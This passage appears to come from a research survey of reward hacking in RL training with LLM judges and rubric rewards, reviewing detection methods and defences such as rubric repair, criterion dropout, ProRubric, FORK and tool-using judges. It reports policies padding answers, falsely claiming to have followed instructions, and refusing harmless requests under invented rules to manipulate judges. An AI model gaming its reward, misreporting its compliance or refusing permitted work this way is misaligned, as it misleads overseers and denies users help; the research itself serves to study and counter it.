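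With Qwen3.5-Plus as its model, the agent detected hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of when the hacking began were off by 20 steps on average. Four of its estimates fell within the range that the different thresholds allowed, and the other two were 5 and 6 steps outside it. The general coding agent Claude Code, running on the same model, was off by 33 steps on average. Simpler monitors, which looked at 16 fixed steps one at a time, raised no alarm in three of the six runs, and showing them the scores didn't help. A run of the specialized agent cost about five cents.

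The agent sometimes found roughly when the hacking began but misidentified its cause. In the run with the warm-tone bias, it placed the onset only seven steps late but described the problem as padding with commentary. A more serious limit is that every run in the test contained hacking. The researchers had two runs without hacking but left them out, so the agent's false-alarm rate is unknown. A planted bias towards one feature is probably also easier to spot than the mixture of small biases in a real judge.

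### Predicting which flaw a policy will find

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, try to predict the first exploit before training starts. GRPO can reinforce a trick only if the policy tries it and the judge accepts it. They define a trick's exposure as the expected number of times per step that both happen:

$$\text{exposure} = N\,\hat{p}\,f,$$

where $N$ is the number of responses per step, $\hat{p}$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that use the trick, and $f$ is the share of those that the judge wrongly accepts. In their experiments $N$ was 256. A trick that appears in 4% of responses and works 60% of the time earns about six rewards per step. One that works 90% of the time but appears in only 0.3% of responses earns fewer than one, so the policy should find the first trick sooner.

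The experiments testing this used math problems and judges that could see the correct answer. The 14 tricks were known ways to fool such judges, such as submitting a single bracket or claiming to be right without giving an answer. In 12 of the main runs, the policy began to exploit a trick. The first trick it exploited was the one with the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the one with the highest acceptance rate in only six.

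A judge's accuracy was a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit it. Policies exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three of its runs on hard problems, but exploited a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one. Two of the tricks fooled the more accurate judge much more easily.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. An accepted trick gets an advantage of about 1.9 when the judge accepts 20% of the responses to a problem, but only about 0.7 when it accepts 65%. Hard-to-verify tasks near the limit of a policy's ability may therefore be riskier than easy ones.

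Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter policy contained one of the tricks, so the researchers had to add them through fine-tuning. Without the added examples, no exploitation occurred within 300 steps. Wang and colleagues similarly attribute their two runs without hacking to the rarity of the planted features. For essays or medical advice, measuring exposure would first require a complete list of the judge's flaws, which nobody has.

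### Reasoning judges and a fooled reference judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, by researchers at Meta and Yale, tested whether a judge that reasons before scoring is safer. It used a setup like that of Gao and colleagues, with GPT-OSS-120B's scores standing in for true quality. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to reproduce these scores, which ran from 0 to 9. Some gave a score immediately, while others first learned to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning. Each then served as the judge while GRPO trained small policies for up to 1,200 steps.

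Every judge that didn't reason led to obvious reward hacking. Most policies eventually received the maximum score from their own judge, while the scores GPT-OSS-120B gave them collapsed. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed the collapse and allowed a higher peak before it. Giving the largest judge a rubric for each prompt, written by GPT-OSS-120B, didn't prevent the hacking, and neither did adding a KL penalty in a separate test.

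Policies trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters received rising scores from both the training judge and GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. By the usual test, which compares the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge, these policies had really improved.

The researchers read 100 responses from one of the policies, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, and found the same manipulation throughout. The policy refused harmless requests based on a made-up rule, then added text that presented the refusal as correct. GPT-OSS-120B's prompt already included an instruction to watch for manipulative responses, and more specific warnings didn't help.

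The manipulation also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that was not used in training. On Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy to Gemini 2.0 Flash in 89.6% of comparisons, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. A policy trained with a pairwise reasoning judge did even better, and on the benchmark's difficult general prompts it won 86.2% of comparisons, close to the 86.8% won by OpenAI's o3. It used a related manipulation that led GPT-4.1 to treat invented requirements as the user's own. Policies trained from two Qwen models did not reach similar scores on Arena-Hard, so the starting model matters.

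The judges' agreement with GPT-OSS-120B on a fixed set of responses did little to predict these failures. The largest judge without reasoning scored 87.8 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9, yet the policies trained against them failed in very different ways. A judge that imitates a larger model's reasoning probably also picks up that model's weaknesses, so a policy that learns to fool the judge can fool the larger model too. Policies trained against judges that had skipped the imitation stage hacked them in the ordinary way, which GPT-OSS-120B could detect.

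This result makes it less certain that GPT-OSS-120B was as reliable a strong judge as it appeared in Mahmoud and colleagues' study. Their medical runs with the 7-billion-parameter policy ended at step 475, well before manipulation rose sharply in the Meta and Yale experiment. The rewards and prompts also differed, so a longer run might not have produced manipulation. Using three reference judges from different companies makes it less likely that they share the same weakness, but GPT-4.1's scores show that a policy can fool a judge it never trained against.

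## Measures tested against rubric gaming

In the second half of 2026, several teams tested ways to make rubric rewards harder to exploit. Most kept GRPO and changed the formula that turns verdicts into a reward, the evidence a judge needs before giving a verdict, or the rubric itself.

### Repairing the rubric before training

A rubric for a question about the capital of France might check only that the response names Paris. A response that also places Paris in Asia would then get full marks. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for such gaps by attacking each rubric before a policy trains on it.

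The RubricArmor method starts with a rubric that a language model writes from the prompt alone. An attacker then writes a response that should satisfy every criterion despite a serious flaw. The attack succeeds if the judge gives the response full marks and a second judge confirms that the flaw is there and makes the response much worse. A repair model then revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the flawed response now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. The cycle stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row bring no accepted change.

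On nine sets of response pairs with known preferences, accuracy in identifying the better response was 70.1% with the original rubrics and 77.1% with the repaired ones. The best competing method reached 74.0%. Accuracy with the repaired rubrics fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described a possible flaw instead of writing out a flawed response, and to 72.8% when it wrote a response without a deliberate flaw. The repairs mostly rewrote existing criteria, so on one benchmark the average rubric grew only from 4.36 criteria to 4.66.

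The gains in training were smaller. Yang and colleagues trained three Qwen models with GRPO on 2,000 user prompts. For Qwen2.5-7B, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 28.9% before training, 30.2% after training with the original rubrics and 33.6% with the repaired ones. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 40.0%, 41.7% and 42.4%.

Yang and colleagues did not measure whether policies exploited the repaired rubrics less, and call their results indirect evidence on that point. In the main experiments, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also served as the attacker, the second judge, the repairer and the reviewer. If it classified the full bicarbonate dose as safe, it would probably never report that dose as a flaw. An attacker with seven attempts also tests a rubric much less thoroughly than a policy that generates thousands of rollouts.

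### Dropping criteria during training

*Rubric Dropout*, from a team led by Scale AI, keeps the rubric as written but scores each training step on a random part of it. The researchers trained Qwen3 models on medical and scientific prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on other prompts, and both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger "gold" judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the responses. The gold judge costs 20 times as much per token, too much to use for every rollout.

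The researchers track two signs of hacking. The proxy–gold gap is the training judge's score minus the gold judge's. The overclaim fraction is the share of all criteria that the training judge passes and the gold judge rejects. After 600 steps of ordinary medical training, the training judge passed 87.7% of the criteria with positive weights and the gold judge passed 48.7%, a gap of 39.0 points. The overclaim fraction was slightly higher, at 41.5%, because the gold judge passed some criteria that the training judge rejected (2.5% of the total).

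Suppose a rubric has six equally weighted criteria, five about content and one about good organization. Each step drops three of the six at random.

| Rollout | Criteria met | Full rubric | Step that keeps 1, 3 and 6 | Step that keeps 2, 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin answer | 1 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Thin answer with a tidy summary | 1, 6 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Full answer, badly organized | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 1 |

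There are 20 ways to keep three of the six criteria. The full answer beats the plain thin answer in all 20, but the tidy summary beats the thin answer in only 10, so a trick that satisfies one criterion does not reliably earn a reward.

All rollouts in a group share the same subset so that their scores are comparable. The judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra calls.

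The researchers also analyze the advantage before GRPO divides it by the standard deviation. Let $\delta_k$ be a rollout's verdict on criterion $k$ minus the group's average verdict, and let $f$ be the probability of dropping each criterion. The rollout's weighted lead over the group, $u$, then has

$$\mathbb{E}[u] = (1-f)\sum_k w_k \delta_k, \qquad \text{Var}[u] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2.$$

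On average, dropout shrinks every lead by the same factor, but the noise is largest relative to the lead when one heavily weighted criterion supplies most of it. The researchers offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have shown that it explains their results.

The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter policy. Except for the peak, the figures are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Prompts | Criteria dropped | Peak gold score | Gold score | Proxy–gold gap | Overclaim fraction |
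|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 | 40.4 |
| Medicine | About half | 31.5 | 30.1 | 38.4 | 37.2 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 |
| Science | About half | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 | 29.5 |

Dropout barely changed the peak gold score and mainly slowed the decline after it. In science, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with it. A team with a gold judge could get most of the benefit by stopping training at the peak, so dropout is most useful to a team that can't tell when the score has peaked.

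The results are less consistent for smaller models. With 1.7 billion parameters, dropping half the medical criteria did not raise the gold score, and the gap grew from 50.0 to 52.5 points. With about 60% of the criteria dropped, the 8-billion-parameter medical policy did slightly worse than with ordinary training, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes a good answer. Almost every result comes from a single run.

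Dropping criteria individually also works badly when several of them repeat the same requirement. One medical rubric in the training data covers the age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Four of its 16 criteria concern why the injury becomes rarer with age, and one of these requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity". If three criteria repeat a requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight.

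The researchers therefore group criteria with similar wording and keep or drop each group as a whole. For the 8-billion-parameter policy, this raised the gold score by another 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science. The criterion about the exact phrase is still bad, though, and still counts whenever its group is kept.

### Criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the padding to the weighted sum, because a response that misses the most important decision can make up the lost points with easy additions. A policy trained on a weighted sum answered the one-sentence prompt "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had written for that case. One required that the advice to see a doctor not be buried in text.

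The incentive to game the rubric can be measured before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. Recommending an unnecessary, risky test raised it by 0.3 points.

Their method, ProRubric, sorts a rubric's criteria into two to five dimensions that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go. The judge gives one verdict per dimension, and a dimension counts only if all its criteria hold. Each dimension also has a failure clause, for instance that it fails if the response delays urgent care. If the criteria are independent and the policy meets criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$, the value of improving on it is

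$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell} \prod_{j \in I_k,\, j \neq i} p_j,$$

where $W_k$ is the total weight of its dimension and $I_k$ is the set of criteria in it. Suppose a dimension carries half the rubric's weight and has three equal criteria. Under a weighted sum, meeting one of them 10 percentage points more often always adds about 0.017 to the expected reward. Under ProRubric, it adds 0.002 if the policy meets each of the other two 20% of the time, and about 0.04 if it meets them 90% of the time. Scattered additions earn almost nothing, and completing a nearly complete stage earns a lot.

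The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the rubric written for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on general criteria that are supported by a consensus of physicians and were never used in training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both, and each result for a trained model is an average over three runs.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
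|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score with the whole rubric in view | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shorter answers were hardly more appropriate, so length isn't the whole problem. Regrouping the criteria without rewording them recovered almost a third of the loss. A single overall score did as well as ProRubric, which fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that overall scores worked better than adding up weights. For medical advice, a team could therefore get most of this benefit without building any dimensions. In science, keeping the original wording recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, while ProRubric recovered 7.5.

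MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, provides some evidence that doesn't depend on a judge's scores. Training with the weighted sum lowered accuracy from 65.2% to 62.6%, while ProRubric left it nearly unchanged at 65.1%.

The ProRubric policy's responses are still much less appropriate than the untrained model's. The reward still adds up the dimensions, so padding can raise it by completing another dimension. Responses grew from about 3,000 characters to 9,800. When two judges compared responses without a rubric, they disagreed on whether the ProRubric policy was better than the untrained model.

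### A reward for precision

A coverage reward resembles recall, the share of relevant items that a search engine finds. It doesn't measure precision, the share of returned items that are relevant. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adds precision to the reward, so that every unnecessary or false sentence lowers the reward.

Their method, FORK, first splits a response into sentences. The judge decides which sentences help to meet which criteria. Each criterion has one credit, which it divides equally among its sentences, so four sentences that repeat the same point get a quarter each. The judge sets a threshold for the response, and a sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches it. The judge also checks separately whether each sentence is true. Precision $P$ is the share of sentences that are both necessary and true, and the reward combines it with coverage $C$:

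$$R = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,C}{\beta^2 P + C}.$$

A larger $\beta$ gives coverage more influence. Suppose a response has ten sentences, of which four are necessary and true, so its precision is 0.4, and its coverage is 0.8. With $\beta = 1$, the reward is 0.53. If the policy adds ten sentences, of which only one is necessary and true, coverage might rise to 0.9, but precision falls to 0.25. The reward then drops to 0.39, whereas a reward based on coverage alone would have risen.

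Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical prompts and used GPT-5.4 to grade the results. For the win rates, GPT-5.4 compared responses from the trained and untrained models without seeing a rubric.

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Win rate | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 |
| Coverage | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Coverage with OnlineRubrics | 38.7 | 26.8 | 10.6% | 8,736 |
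| Coverage plus two general criteria | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Overall preference over an untrained response | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK, $\beta = 1$ | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0% | 3,533 |

With $\beta = 1.25$, FORK matched the coverage of the ordinary reward (35.8) and kept precision at 49.0. The two general criteria in the fourth row require everything in a response to be necessary and true. They had little effect, perhaps because two criteria carry little weight in a long rubric.

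With the overall preference reward, the judge simply decides whether a rollout is better than a response from the untrained model, considering coverage, necessity and truth together. Its win rate was surprisingly almost as high as FORK's. On HealthBench, it scored 71.6% and FORK scored 74.1%. FORK's clearest advantage is better coverage.

The win rates come from the judge prompt that Mahmoud and colleagues used, which ranks short, accurate answers above long lists with errors. FORK trains for much the same preference, but it still won 84.8% of comparisons with a different prompt.

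The method also depends on difficult judgments. The training judge's verdicts on whether a sentence is necessary had a correlation of only 0.53 with the majority verdict of three frontier models, compared with 0.70 for its verdicts on whether a sentence is true.

### Evidence before a verdict

All these rewards still depend on a judge that may credit missing content, an error that *MetaRubric* (2026) calls "vacuous credit". *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy that earned such credit by increasingly claiming to satisfy the rubric, even when the requested derivation or explanation was missing. By step 600, all eight rollouts got full marks on 41.2% of the prompts, so the rubric score could no longer distinguish between rollouts on those prompts. The researchers regraded suspicious responses with a judge that had to quote supporting text for each content criterion. They did this only to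 analyze the training run, so it doesn't show that training on such a reward would make a policy behave better.

A judge can check some criteria by running a program. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained judges to use a Python interpreter. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, combine the same tool with rubrics. Their judge decides which criteria need a program and writes it, whereas RLR3 sends certain criteria to a fixed checker.

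ReVeR consists of two models with 4 billion parameters each. The first reads only the instruction and writes hard rules, which a response meets or fails, and principles, which the judge scores from 0 to 100. The second model is the judge, and it evaluates one response at a time. The reward is the number of hard rules met plus the average principle score divided by 101. The principle term is always below 1, so high principle scores can't make up for a broken rule.

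One prompt requires a college recommendation in which the letter p appears at least 15 times. It appears 16 times in the first response and 13 times in the second. ReVeR's judge counted the letters with a program and preferred the first response in all six runs. Rubric-ARM's judge had the same rule but only read the responses, and it chose the second every time.

Liu and Wang then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using different judges. The scores below are for IFEval, where a checker tests whether a response follows every instruction in the prompt. The last column shows how many of the 541 responses end by claiming to have followed the instructions.

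| Source of reward | IFEval, strict | Explicit claims of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.1% | 1 |
| Rubric-RM, no tools | 75.0% | 1 |
| Rubric-ARM, no tools | 63.4% | 56 |
| ReVeR | 76.0% | at most 2 |

With Rubric-ARM's judge, the policy learned to claim success while following fewer instructions. Its Arena-Hard score still rose from 52.9 to 62.0, so a test with a language model as judge would have counted the run as a success. This is some of the clearest evidence on any of these measures, because a program measured the failure. It doesn't show that the interpreter made the difference, because Rubric-RM's judge also has no tools, yet its policy improved and made almost no such claims. ReVeR also differs from both in how it writes rubrics and in scoring responses one at a time.

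A program can count words or check a sum, but it can't tell whether advice is kind or an ending is flat. Further training ReVeR's rubric writer with reinforcement learning raised average accuracy on preference pairs from 68.1% to 69.1%, but on instruction-following prompts it lowered the rubrics' agreement with expert-written ones from an F1 score of 46.3 to 38.1. General qualities such as accuracy replaced many explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish.

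### Remedies that backfired

Giving more weight to rubric criteria that penalize errors did not help when Ryu and colleagues tried it. The policy's precision was 24.2, compared with 25.5 under the original weights, and its win rate on HealthBench fell from 7.1% to 6.3%. Mahmoud and colleagues had found that most criteria reward the presence of something and few penalize errors, and increasing the weights of existing criteria can't penalize a mistake that none of them mentions.

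The other attempt, POW3R, gives more weight to criteria whose verdicts vary within a group, because those separate the rollouts best. When *Rubric Dropout* tested a version of it, the average gold score was 27.0, below the 28.2 of ordinary training, and the overclaim fraction was the highest of the paper's medical runs with the 8-billion-parameter policy. The paper suggests that POW3R puts the most pressure on the criteria the policy is just learning to game. This is weak evidence against the original method, because the test was a single run of a simplified version.

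A penalty can also worsen the behavior it is meant to control. In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer* (2026), a format penalty raised verbatim copying to 0.99, compared with 0.27 under cleaning alone.

### Which measures might help a policy that judges itself

Most of the reported gains are based on scores from another language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro or GPT-5.4). They call for caution, because some policies that learned to manipulate GPT-OSS-120B also fooled GPT-4.1. The exam questions and the IFEval checker avoid this problem, but they test only a small part of what the rewards are meant to improve.

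None of the five main methods has been tested with the policy as its own judge. The nearest evidence comes from *Rubric Curriculum RL*, where the judge was a frozen copy of the starting policy. Training on a fixed rubric with absolute scores raised a measure of repeated phrases in the policy's stories from 11.5 to 13.6, and some stories contained stray symbols mid-sentence. With pairwise comparisons and changing criteria, the measure fell to 7.5.

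We can only infer how well the other measures would carry over. Running programs seems the safest measure, because a program's count of the p's in a response doesn't depend on the judge's weights. A policy could still write a bad program or not run one, so the training system should ideally choose the checks. The de-anchored reward has a similar advantage for tasks with short answers, since the judge must give its own answer first.

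Repairing rubrics in advance should also help, as long as a different model attacks and repairs them and can add facts the policy lacks. If the policy repaired its own rubrics, they would probably keep its blind spots.

Criterion dropout is easy to add to self-judging because it changes only which verdicts count. It should weaken tricks that work on one criterion. It would do little against a judge that becomes more lenient on every criterion or shares the policy's false beliefs, because those errors remain no matter which criteria the system drops.

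ProRubric and FORK require harder judgments. A small policy may not reliably judge whether five requirements are all met. FORK's credit for necessary sentences could still discourage repetition, but its truth check would rely on the policy's existing knowledge. A separate model or a search tool should therefore probably check the facts, even if the policy judges everything else.

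## Comparison with scalar reward models and RLHF

A policy that grades itself against a rubric differs from RLHF in using AI judgments instead of human labels, written reasoning instead of a score alone, and explicit criteria instead of unstated preferences. Each change can happen without the others. DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness reward model differed only in the source of its labels, since DeepSeek-V3 chose the better responses but the result was an ordinary scalar model. A judge that reasons in writing but learns from human comparisons differs only in its written reasoning. Rubrics written by physicians add explicit criteria, but people still set the standard.

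Most experiments make two or three of these changes at once, and often use a larger judge as well. A few come close to isolating a single change.

### Written reasoning

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, trained a single network that compares two responses in a fast or a slow mode. In fast mode, its first token indicates the better response, which takes about as much compute as a scalar score. In slow mode, it generates reasoning before giving its choice. With Qwen3-8B as the base, the fast mode averaged 77.6 on three benchmarks and the slow mode averaged 84.2.

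That accuracy may not carry over to training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* trained Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to compare short stories, some answering immediately and others reasoning first. A frozen 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on Reddit votes, supplied their labels and also rated the final policies. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the frozen judge more often. But when the judges were used to train policies with DPO on freshly written pairs, those that answered immediately led to a better peak in seven of eight settings. Their policies also lost less after the peak, an average of 60 Elo points compared with 130 for policies trained with reasoning judges.

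This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the immediate judges learned by imitating labels and the reasoning judges by GRPO. The 32B judge also answers immediately, so it may share the immediate judges' biases. When a different Qwen model compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose those from policies trained with immediate judges only 42 times. In one setting, 94% of the stories from such a policy began with the same line. The Meta and Yale experiment also favors reasoning judges, since every judge there that didn't reason led to obvious reward hacking. Reasoning clearly helps judges on fixed tests, but whether it makes a better training reward is still unsettled.

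### Checklists against reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to isolating the effect of explicit criteria. In its method, Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF), four small Qwen models write responses of varying quality to each of 130,000 real user instructions. Qwen2.5-72B then lists the ways a response could fail, as weighted yes-or-no questions. In early runs, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself, so the researchers added a requirement to every checklist that the response answer directly, without irrelevant material and in a suitable tone.

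The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, writes two responses to each instruction. Qwen2.5-72B scores each response on each question 25 times, from 0 to 100, and the system averages the 25 scores. If a program can check a requirement exactly, its result counts for half of the score. The researchers keep the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one question and train the policy on them with DPO.

"Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models" compares DPO on response pairs ranked by checklist scores with DPO on pairs ranked by two scalar reward models, and on pairs ranked by Qwen2.5-72B with a nearly identical prompt but no checklist. Three of the benchmarks, IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench, test whether a response meets explicit requirements. The other two, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, cover general requests.

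| Source of preferences | IFEval, strict | InFoBench | FollowBench, all requirements met | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Scalar, Skywork (27B) | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| Scalar, ArmoRM (8B) | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, no checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B with checklists (RLCF) | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

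The 72B judge improved the policy on all five benchmarks when given a checklist and made it worse on all five without one. The improvement on strict IFEval was negligible, though the loose score rose from 75.0 to 77.3. The programs explain only part of the difference, since the FollowBench score was 73.8 without them.

The table only partly supports the paper's title. Checklists, which record explicit requirements, beat both scalar models at following them. On general requests, Skywork did slightly better than checklists on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval.

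A checklist also has to add information beyond the instruction. When Qwen2.5-72B wrote the checklists from the instructions without seeing any responses, the trained model scored 69.5 on strict IFEval, lower than before training.

The scalar models were much better at picking the preferred response on RewardBench. Skywork was right on 93.0% of safety pairs and 98.1% of reasoning pairs, compared with 71.4% and 88.5% for the checklists. But training with Skywork as the reward model still made the policy worse on IFEval and FollowBench.

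RLCF's scores take a lot of compute to produce. Grading took 92 hours on eight H100 GPUs, while training took about three. With five samples per question instead of 25, grading took 40 hours, but the gains on FollowBench became less consistent.

### Judges trained on synthetic labels

*RLLM*, by Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues, compares generative judges with scalar reward models and checkers on three kinds of task: math problems with simple answers, math and physics problems with answers that a checker often can't compare (such as equations), and open-ended instructions. The paper calls a generative judge a "language model as a reward model", or LM-as-RM.

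The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, generated 16 solutions to each of a set of math problems, and GPT-OSS-120B, rather than people, labeled them right or wrong. The judge, Qwen3-32B, was then trained with GRPO on about 18,800 examples to reason and then predict those labels. The table shows how the policy performed after training on math problems with complicated answers, when no judge had access to the correct answers.

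| Source of reward | Average of five math contests | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 35.2 | 15.6 |
| Scalar, Skywork-V2 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 36.0 | 16.9 |
| Scalar, AceMath (7B, specialized in math) | 36.1 | 16.2 |
| Generative, Llama-3.1-8B | 35.7 | 15.7 |
| Generative, Qwen3-1.7B (the policy's own model) | 38.8 | 17.8 |
| Generative, GPT-OSS-120B | 41.3 | 16.4 |
| Generative, Qwen3-32B | 41.9 | 16.5 |
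| Generative, Qwen3-32B trained as a judge | 43.4 | 18.8 |

Two of these judges use the same Llama model, one with a scalar output and one with written evaluations, and they did about equally well. The best generative judge has four times as many parameters as any of the scalar models, so size probably explains some of its lead. Size can't explain everything, because the 1.7B model judging its own answers beat every scalar model. The simplest reading is that a judge for math needs to be good at math, and Qwen3 models are good at math.

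The checker did well only on problems with simple answers. On those problems, training with the checker gave a math average of 39.6, compared with 40.9 for training with a judge that was also given the correct answers. On problems with complicated answers, the averages were 35.7 with the checker and 43.2 with that judge. The judge that was not given the correct answers did just as well, at 43.4.

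The source of the judge's training data also mattered. Qwen3-32B judges trained on other models' responses became more accurate on similar responses but didn't improve the policy further. When Qwen3-1.7B was trained to judge its own solutions, its accuracy barely changed (56.6% to 56.9%), and the policy's math average was a point lower than with the untrained judge. A small model may gain little from being trained to judge itself.

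For open-ended instructions, Whitehouse and colleagues used only the untrained Qwen3-1.7B to compare pairs of its own responses. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 43.9%, against 43.0% with the best scalar model. On Arena-Hard's difficult prompts, it scored 8.5, against 6.0 with the best scalar model. On creative writing, the scalar model Athene was slightly ahead, 15.8 to 14.7, but the difference is within the margin of error. The synthetic training has therefore been shown to help only on tasks with right or wrong answers.

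### Errors among the best responses

A reward model can make many mistakes about bad responses without doing much damage. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives this from the KL penalty. If the penalty has coefficient $\beta$, the best attainable policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's reward, and rescales the result. The weight given to a response therefore grows exponentially with its reward.

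To measure the effect of errors, the researchers rank the starting model's responses from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A flawed proxy puts them in a different order, so that a response with true rank $q$ gets proxy rank $f(q)$. The trained policy's win rate against the starting model is then

$$W = \int_0^1 p(u)\, f^{-1}(u)\, du, \qquad p(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)}.$$

Here $f^{-1}(u)$ is the true rank of the response with proxy rank $u$, and $p(u)$ is the density of such responses under the trained policy. With $\beta = 0.1$, 63% of the trained policy's responses fall in the proxy's top tenth and less than 1% fall in its bottom half. A perfect proxy gives a win rate of 90.0%. A proxy that reverses the order of the worse half of responses gives 89.8%, but one that reverses the order of the better half gives 59.5%. The KL distance is the same in all three cases.

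The derivation assumes that equally good responses always get the same proxy score. A real proxy can give a higher score to one of two equally good responses because of its style, so the formula shows where errors do the most harm but doesn't cover every kind of error.

A reward model needs examples of excellent responses to judge the best responses accurately, but the starting model rarely writes any. Stronger models can supply them, but their responses also have distinctive formatting and phrasing. The Bradley–Terry loss does not specify which differences between two responses are relevant, so a scalar model may learn to reward stylistic habits that don't indicate quality in the policy's responses. A rubric criterion such as "recommends urgent imaging" applies equally well to any model's response.

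Zhang and colleagues refine rubrics by comparing strong responses. GPT-4.1 writes a first version from the prompt. The system then scores a pool of responses, takes the top two, and has GPT-4.1 revise the rubric to distinguish them. In one medical case, a girl had chills, double vision and a swollen optic nerve. Two responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnosed a blood clot behind the eyes, and each earned 18 of 20 points. The revised rubric added criteria for urgent imaging and for noting that other nerves might be affected. Only one response included these, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

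The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 5,000 medical prompts with GRPO. Win rates are against Qwen3-8B, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. GPT-4.1 also labeled the pairs for the scalar models.

| Source of reward | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar, pairs from the starting model | 26.8% | 30.4 |
| Scalar, pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 28.0 |
| Scalar, both kinds of pair | 30.7% | 30.3 |
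| Rubric from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 30.0 |
| Rubric refined with one pair from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.5% | 31.6 |
| Rubric refined with four such pairs | 31.4% | 33.5 |
| Rubric refined with four pairs from various strong models | 34.4% | 35.1 |

The unrefined rubric was no better than the ordinary scalar model. Responses from the stronger model, Gemini, improved results, but they raised HealthBench scores only when used with the rubrics. With the scalar model, adding Gemini's responses to those of the starting model raised the win rate but not the HealthBench score, which the researchers take as a sign that the scalar model had learned superficial features. In finance, refining the rubric raised the win rate from 37.2% to 49.6%.

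The comparison still gives rubrics some advantages. GPT-4.1-mini applied them to every rollout, whereas the scalar model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on only 5,000 pairs of each kind. HealthBench also grades with rubrics. The researchers acknowledge that other teams have trained good scalar models on stronger models' responses, using up to 20 million samples.

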